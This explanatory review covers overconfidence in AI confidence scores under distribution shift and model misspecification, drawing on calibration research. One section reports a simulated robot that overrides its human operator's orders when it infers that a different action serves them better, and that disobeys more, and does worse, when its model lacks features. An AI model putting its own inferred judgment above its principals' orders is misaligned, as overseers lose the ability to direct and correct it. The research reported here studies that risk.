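# Overconfidence of AI systems when their assumptions fail: evidence from question answering and active learning

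## What does a confidence score claim, and what does it take for granted?

Many AI systems attach a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each answer. A question-answering program may return "Canberra" with a score of 0.93, or a medical classifier "pneumonia" with 0.71. People and programs read the score as the probability that the answer is right, and act on it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a typical arrangement in which software acts at once on every answer that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. When the scores are too high, the software acts on wrong answers that no one has reviewed.

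A system is overconfident when its confidence scores are higher than its accuracy. Some systems are overconfident on any data. Others had accurate scores when their developers checked them, but they keep giving the same high scores after the conditions of that check no longer hold, and those conditions are not reported with the scores.

### Where the number comes from

Token probability is the score closest to the machinery. A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step its output layer gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For a response of n tokens to a question q, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the formula

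score = [ p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | x₁, q) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, q) ]^(1/n)

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a score of 0.6, which is their geometric mean. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) apply the same mean to the answer's tokens alone. They point out that the score depends on the preceding text, so the same answer can score differently after a bare question than after a prompt that also requests a probability. Every version of the score measures the probability of a particular wording. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe that the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though they mean the same thing. Alves and Vermeersch conclude that no quantity computed during generation is the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

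Systems that choose from a fixed set of options can use a simpler confidence score. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each option's raw output and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and sum to 1. The largest value is the confidence score. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, use this type of score for a system that answers by picking a span of words from a passage.

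Companies often offer their language models through an interface that returns text but no probabilities. A user can still prompt the model to write out a probability, which is called stated confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also counts hedging words as a signal, though a number is easier to check against results. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, and need not base it on a record of past successes.

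A user can also put the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this as

agreement = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / K

where K is the number of samples. If seven of ten runs end in "1912", the score is 0.7. The scale is coarse, since ten samples allow only steps of a tenth, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times over gets a perfect 1.

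The spread of a posterior belongs to Bayesian models, which keep many settings of their parameters in play and weigh them by the evidence. Write θ for one setting and D for the data. The prior p(θ) is the weight of that setting before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the data if that setting is the true one. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) takes these two as the ingredients of the posterior, the weight after the data:

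p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

To answer a new question the model averages the predictions of all settings, using the posterior as weights. Suppose half the weight lies on settings that give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and half on settings that give it 0.1. The average is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every setting gave exactly 0.5, as for a fair coin, but only the divided model could improve its prediction by seeing more data. Lin and colleagues give the standard way to separate these cases:

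total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each setting + disagreement between settings

The total uncertainty is 1 bit of entropy for both models. Disagreement accounts for 0.53 bits in the divided model and none for the coin. A deployed language model has only one setting of its parameters, so this calculation would give zero disagreement however little the model knew. Researchers approximate the spread across parameter settings, for example by comparing several versions of the model.

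### How researchers measure the error

A score is calibrated if, of the answers at 0.8, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The probability on the left is taken over a population of questions and their true answers. A score is therefore calibrated only relative to a particular population, and it can lose that calibration when the population changes, even if the model stays the same.

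No finite test has enough answers at each exact score to check the definition directly. Researchers sort the answers into bands instead, from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If band m holds nₘ of the n answers, with accuracy acc(m) and average score conf(m), the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | acc(m) − conf(m) |

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Researchers usually divide confidence scores into ten bands, as *Binary Classifier Calibration* did in 2014. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh for scores of exactly 1. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bands and how they are drawn can change which of two methods scores better.

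ECE gives the size of the error and hides its direction, so Michael and colleagues borrow a companion measure from psychology:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative result means underconfidence. Because both are averaged over all answers, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. For example, if a system gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 80% right, and 50 at 0.6 and gets 70% right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. Its overconfidence is therefore zero, but its ECE is 0.10. The two measures are equal when confidence exceeds accuracy in every band.

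A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If a system is right 72% of the time, a score of 0.72 on every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are errors. The second ability is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Del and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score doesn't change the AUROC but can make the scores badly calibrated.

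The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the average of (score − outcome)², with the outcome 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration error here is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, averaged over answers. Resolution measures how far each band's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The last part depends only on how often the system is right.

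### One hundred answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions of a familiar kind and gives each answer one of two confidence scores. On new data, it gives each score to the same number of answers as before.

| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Right among 60 answers at 0.9 | 48 (80%) | 30 (50%) |
| Right among 40 answers at 0.6 | 24 (60%) | 14 (35%) |
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.78 |
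| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Overconfidence | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the familiar data, the upper band's score is 0.1 too high and the lower band's is exact, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. On the new data, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.25, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.34. Someone who watches only the scores sees no change. The higher-scoring group is still more accurate, and AUROC falls only a little.

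A developer who has the right answers to some of the new questions could restore calibration by relabeling 0.9 as 0.5 and 0.6 as 0.35. The ranking would not change, and Alves and Vermeersch note that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores cannot repair poor discrimination.

Confidence scores are less reliable on mixed data than either column suggests. If familiar and new questions arrive together, an answer to a familiar question scored at 0.6 is right 60% of the time, while an answer to a new question scored at 0.9 is right only 50% of the time, so the higher score goes to the answer less likely to be right. Kamath and colleagues make the general point that when scores are miscalibrated on some inputs and not on others, ranking answers by confidence also becomes less reliable.

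### Declining to answer

A system that can decline needs a threshold. It answers when its score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the notation of *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), with s(x) = 1 when the system accepts question x and 0 when it abstains,

coverage = P( s(x) = 1 )

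risk = average loss over the questions with s(x) = 1

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 gives 60% coverage on both sets of questions, but the risk is 20% on the familiar questions and 50% on the new ones.

Chow's rule sets the threshold for answering from the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of 0.25, an answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is at least 0.75. This derivation treats the confidence score as the true probability of being right. On the new data, answers scored at 0.9 exceed this threshold but are wrong half the time, so their average penalty is 0.5, twice that of abstaining.

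The score used to decide whether to abstain can come from a model other than the one answering. Kamath and colleagues train a calibrator, a second model that uses features such as the length of the passage and the five highest softmax probabilities to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

### Assumption: new data resemble old data

A taxi driver who has worked in one city for years can estimate a journey time and be right nine times in ten. In a strange city, the driver makes estimates just as readily, but they are less accurate. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume familiar conditions for the correction methods they review: the data for training, adjusting the scores and testing all come from the same distribution. A difference between the old data and the new is called a distribution shift. Data are in-domain if they come from the same source as the training set, and out-of-domain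 otherwise.

Shifts differ in what changes. Let x be the input and y the right answer. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies the common shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social media platforms in which a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either, but the mix of posts differs. A confidence score can still be wrong, because the model learned the relation only for the kinds of inputs in its training examples.

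In label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, which raises the probability that a patient with given symptoms has the disease. Suppose 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. If 20% of people are ill, the probability that someone with a cough is ill is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. Once the outbreak recedes and only 1% are ill, that probability falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. A diagnostic program built on data from the outbreak would still report 67%.

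Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels. After 2020, a doctor might label a chest X-ray pattern as COVID-19 when the same pattern had earlier counted as bacterial pneumonia. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift because nothing the learner saw reflects the change, and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation. Shifts between real datasets seldom fit one category. For example, the question-answering datasets that Kamath and colleagues use differ in passage type, question style and how questions were paired with passages.

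### Assumption: the model can represent the truth

A bus's delay depends on whether the schools are open, but a commuter assumes it depends on the day of the week. After she has kept records for ten years, her average delay for Tuesdays is extremely precise, but it is wrong for every Tuesday in August, when the schools are closed.

Her model is misspecified. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters produces the distribution that generates the data, and misspecified otherwise. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that Bayesian updating on a false model still tends to concentrate the posterior on the best attainable approximations to that distribution. Certainty can therefore grow even when no setting of the parameters is correct.

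### Assumption: a right answer exists among those considered

A witness who picks the likeliest of six faces in a police line-up will pick the wrong person if the culprit is not among them.

Normalization can build this assumption into a score. When a model's stated probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question do not sum to 1, Michael and colleagues divide each by their total. This is sensible when one option is right, but it can inflate scores when none is. If a model gives four wrong options 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is 0.4, and division raises the leading option to 0.5. Softmax builds in the same assumption, because its outputs sum to 1 over whatever options it receives.

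Kamath and colleagues separate two reasons for abstaining that are easy to confuse. The passage may contain no answer, or it may contain one that the system would get wrong. A score that ranks the available answers well can help detect likely wrong answers but fail to detect when the passage contains no answer.

### Assumption: the training examples represent the cases of interest

Suppose a surveyor wants to know the typical rent in a city. Visits take time, so she goes only to flats whose rent she can't guess from the street, such as a converted chapel, a penthouse, or a basement with a garden. She records each rent correctly, but the average of these rents differs from the city's because she left out the flats whose rent was easy to guess.

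In active learning, labels are expensive, so the learner chooses which examples people will label, typically those predicted to be most informative. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that the chosen examples no longer follow the population distribution, while key results in machine learning depend on independent draws from it. The resulting error is called active learning bias. It can arise even if the world doesn't change between training and use, because the learner's own choices make the sample unrepresentative.

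## Why can a model grow more certain when its assumptions are false?

More data normally makes a model more accurate and more certain. When an assumption is false, certainty can keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving, because certainty is calculated as if the assumption were true. A Bayesian posterior, a softmax output and a calibration curve depend on different assumptions, so they fail in different ways.

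### The least bad parameter value

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a model allows only two possibilities: a fair coin, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Both are false. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, that result is about 4 trillion times more probable under the fair coin than under the other. A model that started by giving the two possibilities equal probability would now be almost certain that the coin is fair. Another 100 tosses with the same result would square the ratio and make the model even more certain.

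The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, explains the size of that ratio. If g is the true distribution of the data and p(y | θ) is the distribution under setting θ, then

KL(θ) = average over g of log [ g(y) / p(y | θ) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is 0.02 for the fair coin and 0.31 for the other. After n observations, the posterior odds between two settings are roughly

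log [ p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D) ] ≈ log [ p(θ₁) / p(θ₂) ] + n × [ KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁) ]

How fast the odds grow depends only on the difference between the two divergences. For the same difference, the odds grow just as fast when both settings are very poor as when one of them is exactly right.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit Berk (1966, 1970) with the basic result that, in models with many possible settings, the posterior shrinks to the setting with the smallest divergence, usually written θ*. Their own theorem shows that with enough data the posterior is close to a normal distribution. Its standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n, just as it would if the model were correct, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right.

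A prior that puts all its weight on a false model produces a posterior that does the same, as Kleijn and van der Vaart point out in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), so the posterior cannot move outside the model. A bad prior within the model is less serious than a wrong likelihood. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot correct the effect of a wrong likelihood.

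These limit theorems require the least bad setting to be unique, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement on the prior is not enough to guarantee that the posterior concentrates. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, extends the results to more models by dropping the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that variational Bayes, a faster approximation that researchers use when the exact posterior takes too much computation, centers on the same least bad setting.

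### A straight line fitted to a curve

KL divergence is an average over the data the model has seen, so the least bad setting may be a very bad one elsewhere. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, use a simple example in which the truth is y = x² and the model is y = βx. The model knows the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and has to learn only the slope β. Write m for the posterior mean of β and s for its standard deviation. For this one-parameter model, the update formulas that Sloman and colleagues give reduce to

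1 / s²(new) = 1 / s²(old) + x² / σ²

m(new) = s²(new) × [ m(old) / s²(old) + x·y / σ² ]

The outcome y appears in the second formula but not in the first, so the width of the posterior depends only on where the observations were made and how much noise the model assumes. An analyst could calculate the width before seeing any outcomes, and even a very strange outcome would not change it.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior is flat, and the observations lie evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals.

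| | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of β | 0.087 | 0.0087 |
| Predicted average at x = 3 | 2.25 ± 0.51 | 2.25 ± 0.05 |
| Predicted single observation at x = 3 | 2.25 ± 1.1 | 2.25 ± 0.98 |
| True average at x = 3 | 9 | 9 |

A hundred times more data makes the interval for the average ten times narrower, but the error is still 6.75. The interval for a single observation narrows less, because it includes the noise, which more data cannot remove.

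Between 0 and 1, the line is typically only 0.11 from the curve, much less than the noise. The fit is worst at x = 1, where the line is 0.25 too low, but even there the 95% interval contains about 92% of new observations. A developer who checked the model on more data from the same range would find it close to calibrated.

The data contain some evidence of the mistake. With 100 observations, the misfit adds too little to the overall scatter to notice, but a statistical test for curvature at the usual 5% level would detect it in about 60% of samples. With 10,000 observations, the extra scatter alone would reveal the mistake. The updating formulas do not check for this evidence. Even if the model estimated the noise instead of assuming it, the value would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51, which would hardly change the interval at x = 3.

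The correct model, y = βx², is less certain at x = 3 than the false one, a straight line. With the same 100 observations, it predicts 9 ± 2.2 for a single observation, an interval twice as wide as the straight line's. Someone who chose the model with the narrower interval would therefore choose the wrong one. The even spacing of the observations also kept the fit from being worse. A learner that picks its own points may collect a less representative sample.

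### When misspecification makes a model underconfident

False assumptions don't always make intervals too narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart compare the width of the posterior with how much the estimate would actually vary from one sample to the next. For a single parameter and large n,

variance of the posterior ≈ 1 / (n × V)

actual variance of the estimate ≈ J / (n × V²)

where V measures how sharply the KL divergence curves upward around θ*, and J is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ*. A correct model has J = V, so the two variances agree. If J is larger than V, the posterior is too narrow, and if J is smaller, it is too wide.

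One example is a model that estimates an average and assumes that the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true average more than 99.9% of the time, so the model is underconfident. More data narrows the interval but doesn't correct either percentage, because the actual error shrinks at the same rate. Depending on the true standard deviation, the percentage can be arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%.

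A model can also be underconfident for some inputs and overconfident for others. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) simulates data in which a coin toss decides each observation. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is pure noise with variance σ₀². On tails, both x and y are exactly 0. The model consists of polynomial curves of various degrees and assumes the same noise variance at every x. The best of these curves is a flat line at zero with noise variance σ₀²/2. This variance is right on average, but it is too high at x = 0, where there is no noise, and half the true value everywhere else. Away from zero, a 95% interval from this flat line would contain about 83% of observations.

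As the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree instead of settling on the flat line. These polynomials fit the noise and predict badly. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to averaging over many curves. Averaging curves that all pass close to (0, 0) but differ elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with x, which no single curve in the model can do. The average then does better than the flat line on the logarithmic score, which Bayesian updating favors, but worse on squared error. When they fitted the model without the noiseless points, standard updating worked very well.

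This result limits what we can conclude from the concentration theorems, which require stricter conditions when the model is misspecified. However, it comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether real data produce the same effect. In a related experiment with a single large model instead of a choice among many, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best distribution, but this took far more data than a correct model would need.

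Their remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^w

Ordinary updating uses a learning rate of w = 1. With 100 observations in the polynomial example, their method gave a w of about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes several other ways to choose w, and adds that one learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

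A lower learning rate would do little to correct the straight line's predictions, because it widens the interval without moving its center. For the interval around the predicted average at x = 3 to reach the true value of 9, the learning rate w would have to fall to about 0.006, which amounts to counting 100 observations as roughly half of one.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

The coin model was so certain partly because it had only two candidate settings. Bayesian updating divides each setting's weight by the total weight of all the candidates, so if one loses weight, the others gain it. Softmax classifiers do the same with answers.

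Softmax scores depend only on the differences between a network's raw outputs. Outputs of 10, 8 and 7 give the first option a score of 0.84, and so do outputs of −10, −12 and −13. Low outputs for every option might have indicated that none of them fits, but softmax discards the overall level. The usual training objective is computed from the softmax scores, so training does not push the network to make that level informative.

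The score is best read as a conditional probability, the chance that an answer is right if the list contains a right answer:

P(answer k is right) = P(the list contains the right answer) × P(answer k is right | the list contains it)

If a model's list of possible answers contains the right one only 30% of the time, a score of 0.84 that is well calibrated assuming the right answer is listed corresponds to a probability of only about 0.25. The highest of K scores that sum to 1 is also at least 1/K, so the top score from a classifier with two options is never below 0.5, even when a photograph shows neither. Experimenters can test a language model for this problem by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question.

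Adding "none of these" to the list of possible answers removes the logical difficulty, but the network still has to score that option highly when no other answer is correct. Ordinary training data contain few examples of such cases.

### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a common type of network becomes more certain as inputs get stranger, instead of its scores drifting toward equality. These networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

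Start from an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. The inputs αx lie along a straight ray. A ray can't leave one of these regions and enter it again later, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. From some point on, then, the ray stays in one region forever. In that region the output for class k is

output for class k = α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. If class 1 has the largest vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax score approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.5 × α, the score is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Nothing in the training data supports this growing certainty. The network is extending a straight line, as the model y = βx did at x = 3.

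The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vₖ within a region, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Under this condition, it holds for almost every direction. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all outputs by a constant before the softmax, only slows the rise in confidence toward 1. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It doesn't cover large language models either, because their attention and normalization layers are not piecewise linear and their input tokens come from a finite vocabulary.

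Hein and colleagues measured how confident image classifiers are on unfamiliar pictures. They trained one network on each of four image collections, then recorded each network's average confidence on new images from the same collection, images from a different collection, and blurred random noise.

| Training images | Accuracy, same collection | Confidence, same collection | Confidence, different collection | Confidence, noise |
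|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 0.99 | 0.65 (clothing) | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 96.5% | 0.98 | 0.73 (photos, 10 classes) | 0.72 |
| Photos, 10 classes | 91.1% | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 68.0% | 0.75 | 0.57 (house numbers) | 0.61 |

Confidence on the familiar images exceeds accuracy by at most 0.07. On noise, no answer is right, and equal scores across all classes would give a confidence of 0.1 for the networks with ten classes and 0.01 for the one with a hundred. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, so it has some value as a warning, but it stays far above these levels.

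The researchers also multiplied random images by a growing factor, as in the theorem, until the network reported 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on digits and between 8 and 28 for the others. The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, but when the researchers moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the results still received confidence above 95%.

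Whether a model grows more certain far from its training data depends on its architecture. A radial basis function network adds up terms that each measure closeness to one training example. Far from all the examples, every term is near zero, so the outputs are nearly equal, and so are the softmax scores. A ReLU network can be made to behave similarly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose score dominates all the original ones as inputs move away from the data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. The guarantee concerns inputs very far from the training data, but an unfamiliar photograph may be much closer.

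### A calibration curve from another population

A calibration curve records how often answers at each score turn out to be right. Developers use it to convert raw scores into probabilities. They build the curve from actual results, so they don't need a theory of how the network works, but the probabilities are reliable only if the new questions resemble the ones used to build the curve.

For label shift, as when an outbreak recedes, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Suppose a test reports the probability p that a patient is ill, and that p was calibrated in a population where a share π of patients were ill. In a new population the share is π′. The correct probability becomes

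p′ = p × (π′/π) / [ p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π) ]

If half the patients were ill in the old population and a tenth are in the new one, the ratios of new to old frequency are 0.2 for ill patients and 1.8 for healthy ones. A reported 0.9 probability of illness should then be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.18), or 0.5, and a reported 0.6 should be 0.14.

The same change makes the test underconfident about healthy patients. A reported 0.1 probability of illness means a confidence of 0.9 in "healthy", when the correct figure is 0.99. The two errors may partly cancel in an average over all answers, even though the scores for patients told they are probably ill are badly overstated. If the disease becomes more common instead, both errors reverse direction.

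More calibration data from the old population would only make the curve more precise. With 100 answers at a score of 0.9, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.03, which falls to 0.003 with 10,000 answers. In the example, the error in the new population is 0.4 in both cases. The formula can correct this error if someone knows the new frequency of illness and if the symptoms of ill and healthy patients are unchanged. It does not work for a concept shift.

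### A robot that decides whether to obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), simulated a system that acts on such conclusions. In each round a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot can follow the order or do something else. Each action has ten numerical features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them:

value of action a = θ₁ × φ₁(a) + … + θ₁₀ × φ₁₀(a)

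The person knows the weights θ, but the robot has to infer them from the person's orders, which are sometimes wrong. The simulated person orders each action with a probability proportional to e^(value / β), where a larger β means more mistakes (this β is unrelated to the slope in the earlier example). After each order, the robot finds the weights that make the orders so far most probable, then takes the action with the highest value under those weights.

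Milli and colleagues prove that when a robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior average of the weights does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person never makes mistakes. In the simulations, the robot that used the most probable weights outperformed an always-obedient robot by a growing margin as it learned. It also obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

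The researchers then gave the robot's model the wrong number of features. When the model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than with the correct model, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than with the correct model but gained as much in the long run, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

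Missing features are worse than surplus ones, as an extreme case shows. If the robot's model has only one feature, any weight it could infer favors either the action with the most of that feature or the action with the least, so the other eight actions can never come out best. When the person orders one of those eight for the sake of a feature the model lacks, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake. The straight-line model similarly treated its distance from the curve as noise. With surplus features, the correct weights are still available (the extra ones are zero), and the robot can find them given enough orders.

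A wrong belief about β, which describes how often the person makes mistakes, did less harm. For the robot that used the most probable weights, a wrong β multiplies every weight by the same number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The ranking could change for the robot that used the posterior average, which is optimal under a correct model, because a wrong β changes how much that robot relies on the person's orders relative to the prior.

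Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. A robot that uses the most probable weights should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because it can usually find weights that make a single order best. So the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether weights inferred from that order alone would have led to the same action. If they often would have led to a different one, the model probably lacks features, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete.

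These results come from a small artificial world where values really were weighted sums and the person's mistakes followed a known formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study inferring preferences from behavior more generally, and conclude that even a very slightly wrong model of how people act on their preferences can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. The simulated robot also had no influence on which orders it received. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyze agents that learn from data generated by their own actions, so that an agent acting on a false model can keep producing evidence that supports it.

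## Does confidence that is accurate on familiar data stay accurate on data from elsewhere?

Confidence scores that are accurate on familiar data usually become too high on data from elsewhere, because accuracy tends to fall faster than confidence. The size of the error depends on the network, its training, and how the new data differ. Most of the early evidence came from image classifiers, because researchers can damage a photograph by a measured amount without changing its correct label.

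### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2021

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that neural networks choosing between two classes typically gave well-calibrated scores. They compared older and newer designs on small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an older five-layer network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165. Across the image and text datasets they tested, ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10.

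"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" traces part of this overconfidence to the training objective, which penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by pushing its probabilities toward 1. In one run, this late phase made the probabilities worse on new images while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have kept training.

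Of the corrections tested on the image collections, temperature scaling worked best. It divides a network's raw outputs by one number, T. With T = 2, raw outputs of 10, 8 and 7 give the top answer a score of 0.63 instead of 0.84. The developer picks the T that makes the correct answers to a held-out set of examples most probable. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the ECE to 0.255 because 5,000 held-out images were too few to fit that many numbers.

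These results are for test images of the same kind as the held-out ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the images change. They trained networks on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They compared an uncorrected network with one corrected by temperature scaling and with several methods that average over many networks or parameter settings.

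Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortion increased. The methods had similarly low calibration errors on clean images, but their errors differed more under strong distortion. Temperature scaling was still better calibrated than no correction, but its error rose sharply. The researchers also simulated change in 37 million records of online advertisements by replacing a share of the categorical values with random ones. On this data, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction.

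Ensembles performed best on most of the tests. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, here ten, that start from different random settings and train separately. If two networks each give 0.95 to a different answer, neither answer averages more than 0.5, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than one of the usual size under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage did not come from size alone. In a test on text, the researchers trained a classifier on posts from ten newsgroups and gave it posts from ten others. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts.

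A form of variational Bayes did best on distorted handwritten digits but was the least accurate method on clean ones. It was also hard to get working on ImageNet and on text. Good results on familiar data or on one small test did not reliably predict how well a method would do elsewhere.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found more favorable results for newer designs when they measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer (which uses the same architecture as language models) and MLP-Mixer, were accurate and well calibrated on clean images. Their calibration got worse on distorted images, but more slowly than the other families' did. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated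 under strong distortion.

So the trend that Guo and colleagues found, in which more accurate networks were worse calibrated, did not continue. More training data does not seem to be the reason. Minderer and colleagues trained one ResNet-based model on 1.3 million images and again on 300 million, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 both times. They suspect the architecture is the reason, though they say further work is needed to tell whether the result generalizes.

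Minderer and colleagues also found that the network families with the best calibration on clean images had the best calibration on several changed sets. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, but they applied different methods to the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of network. A method that fits old data closely may fit only that data.

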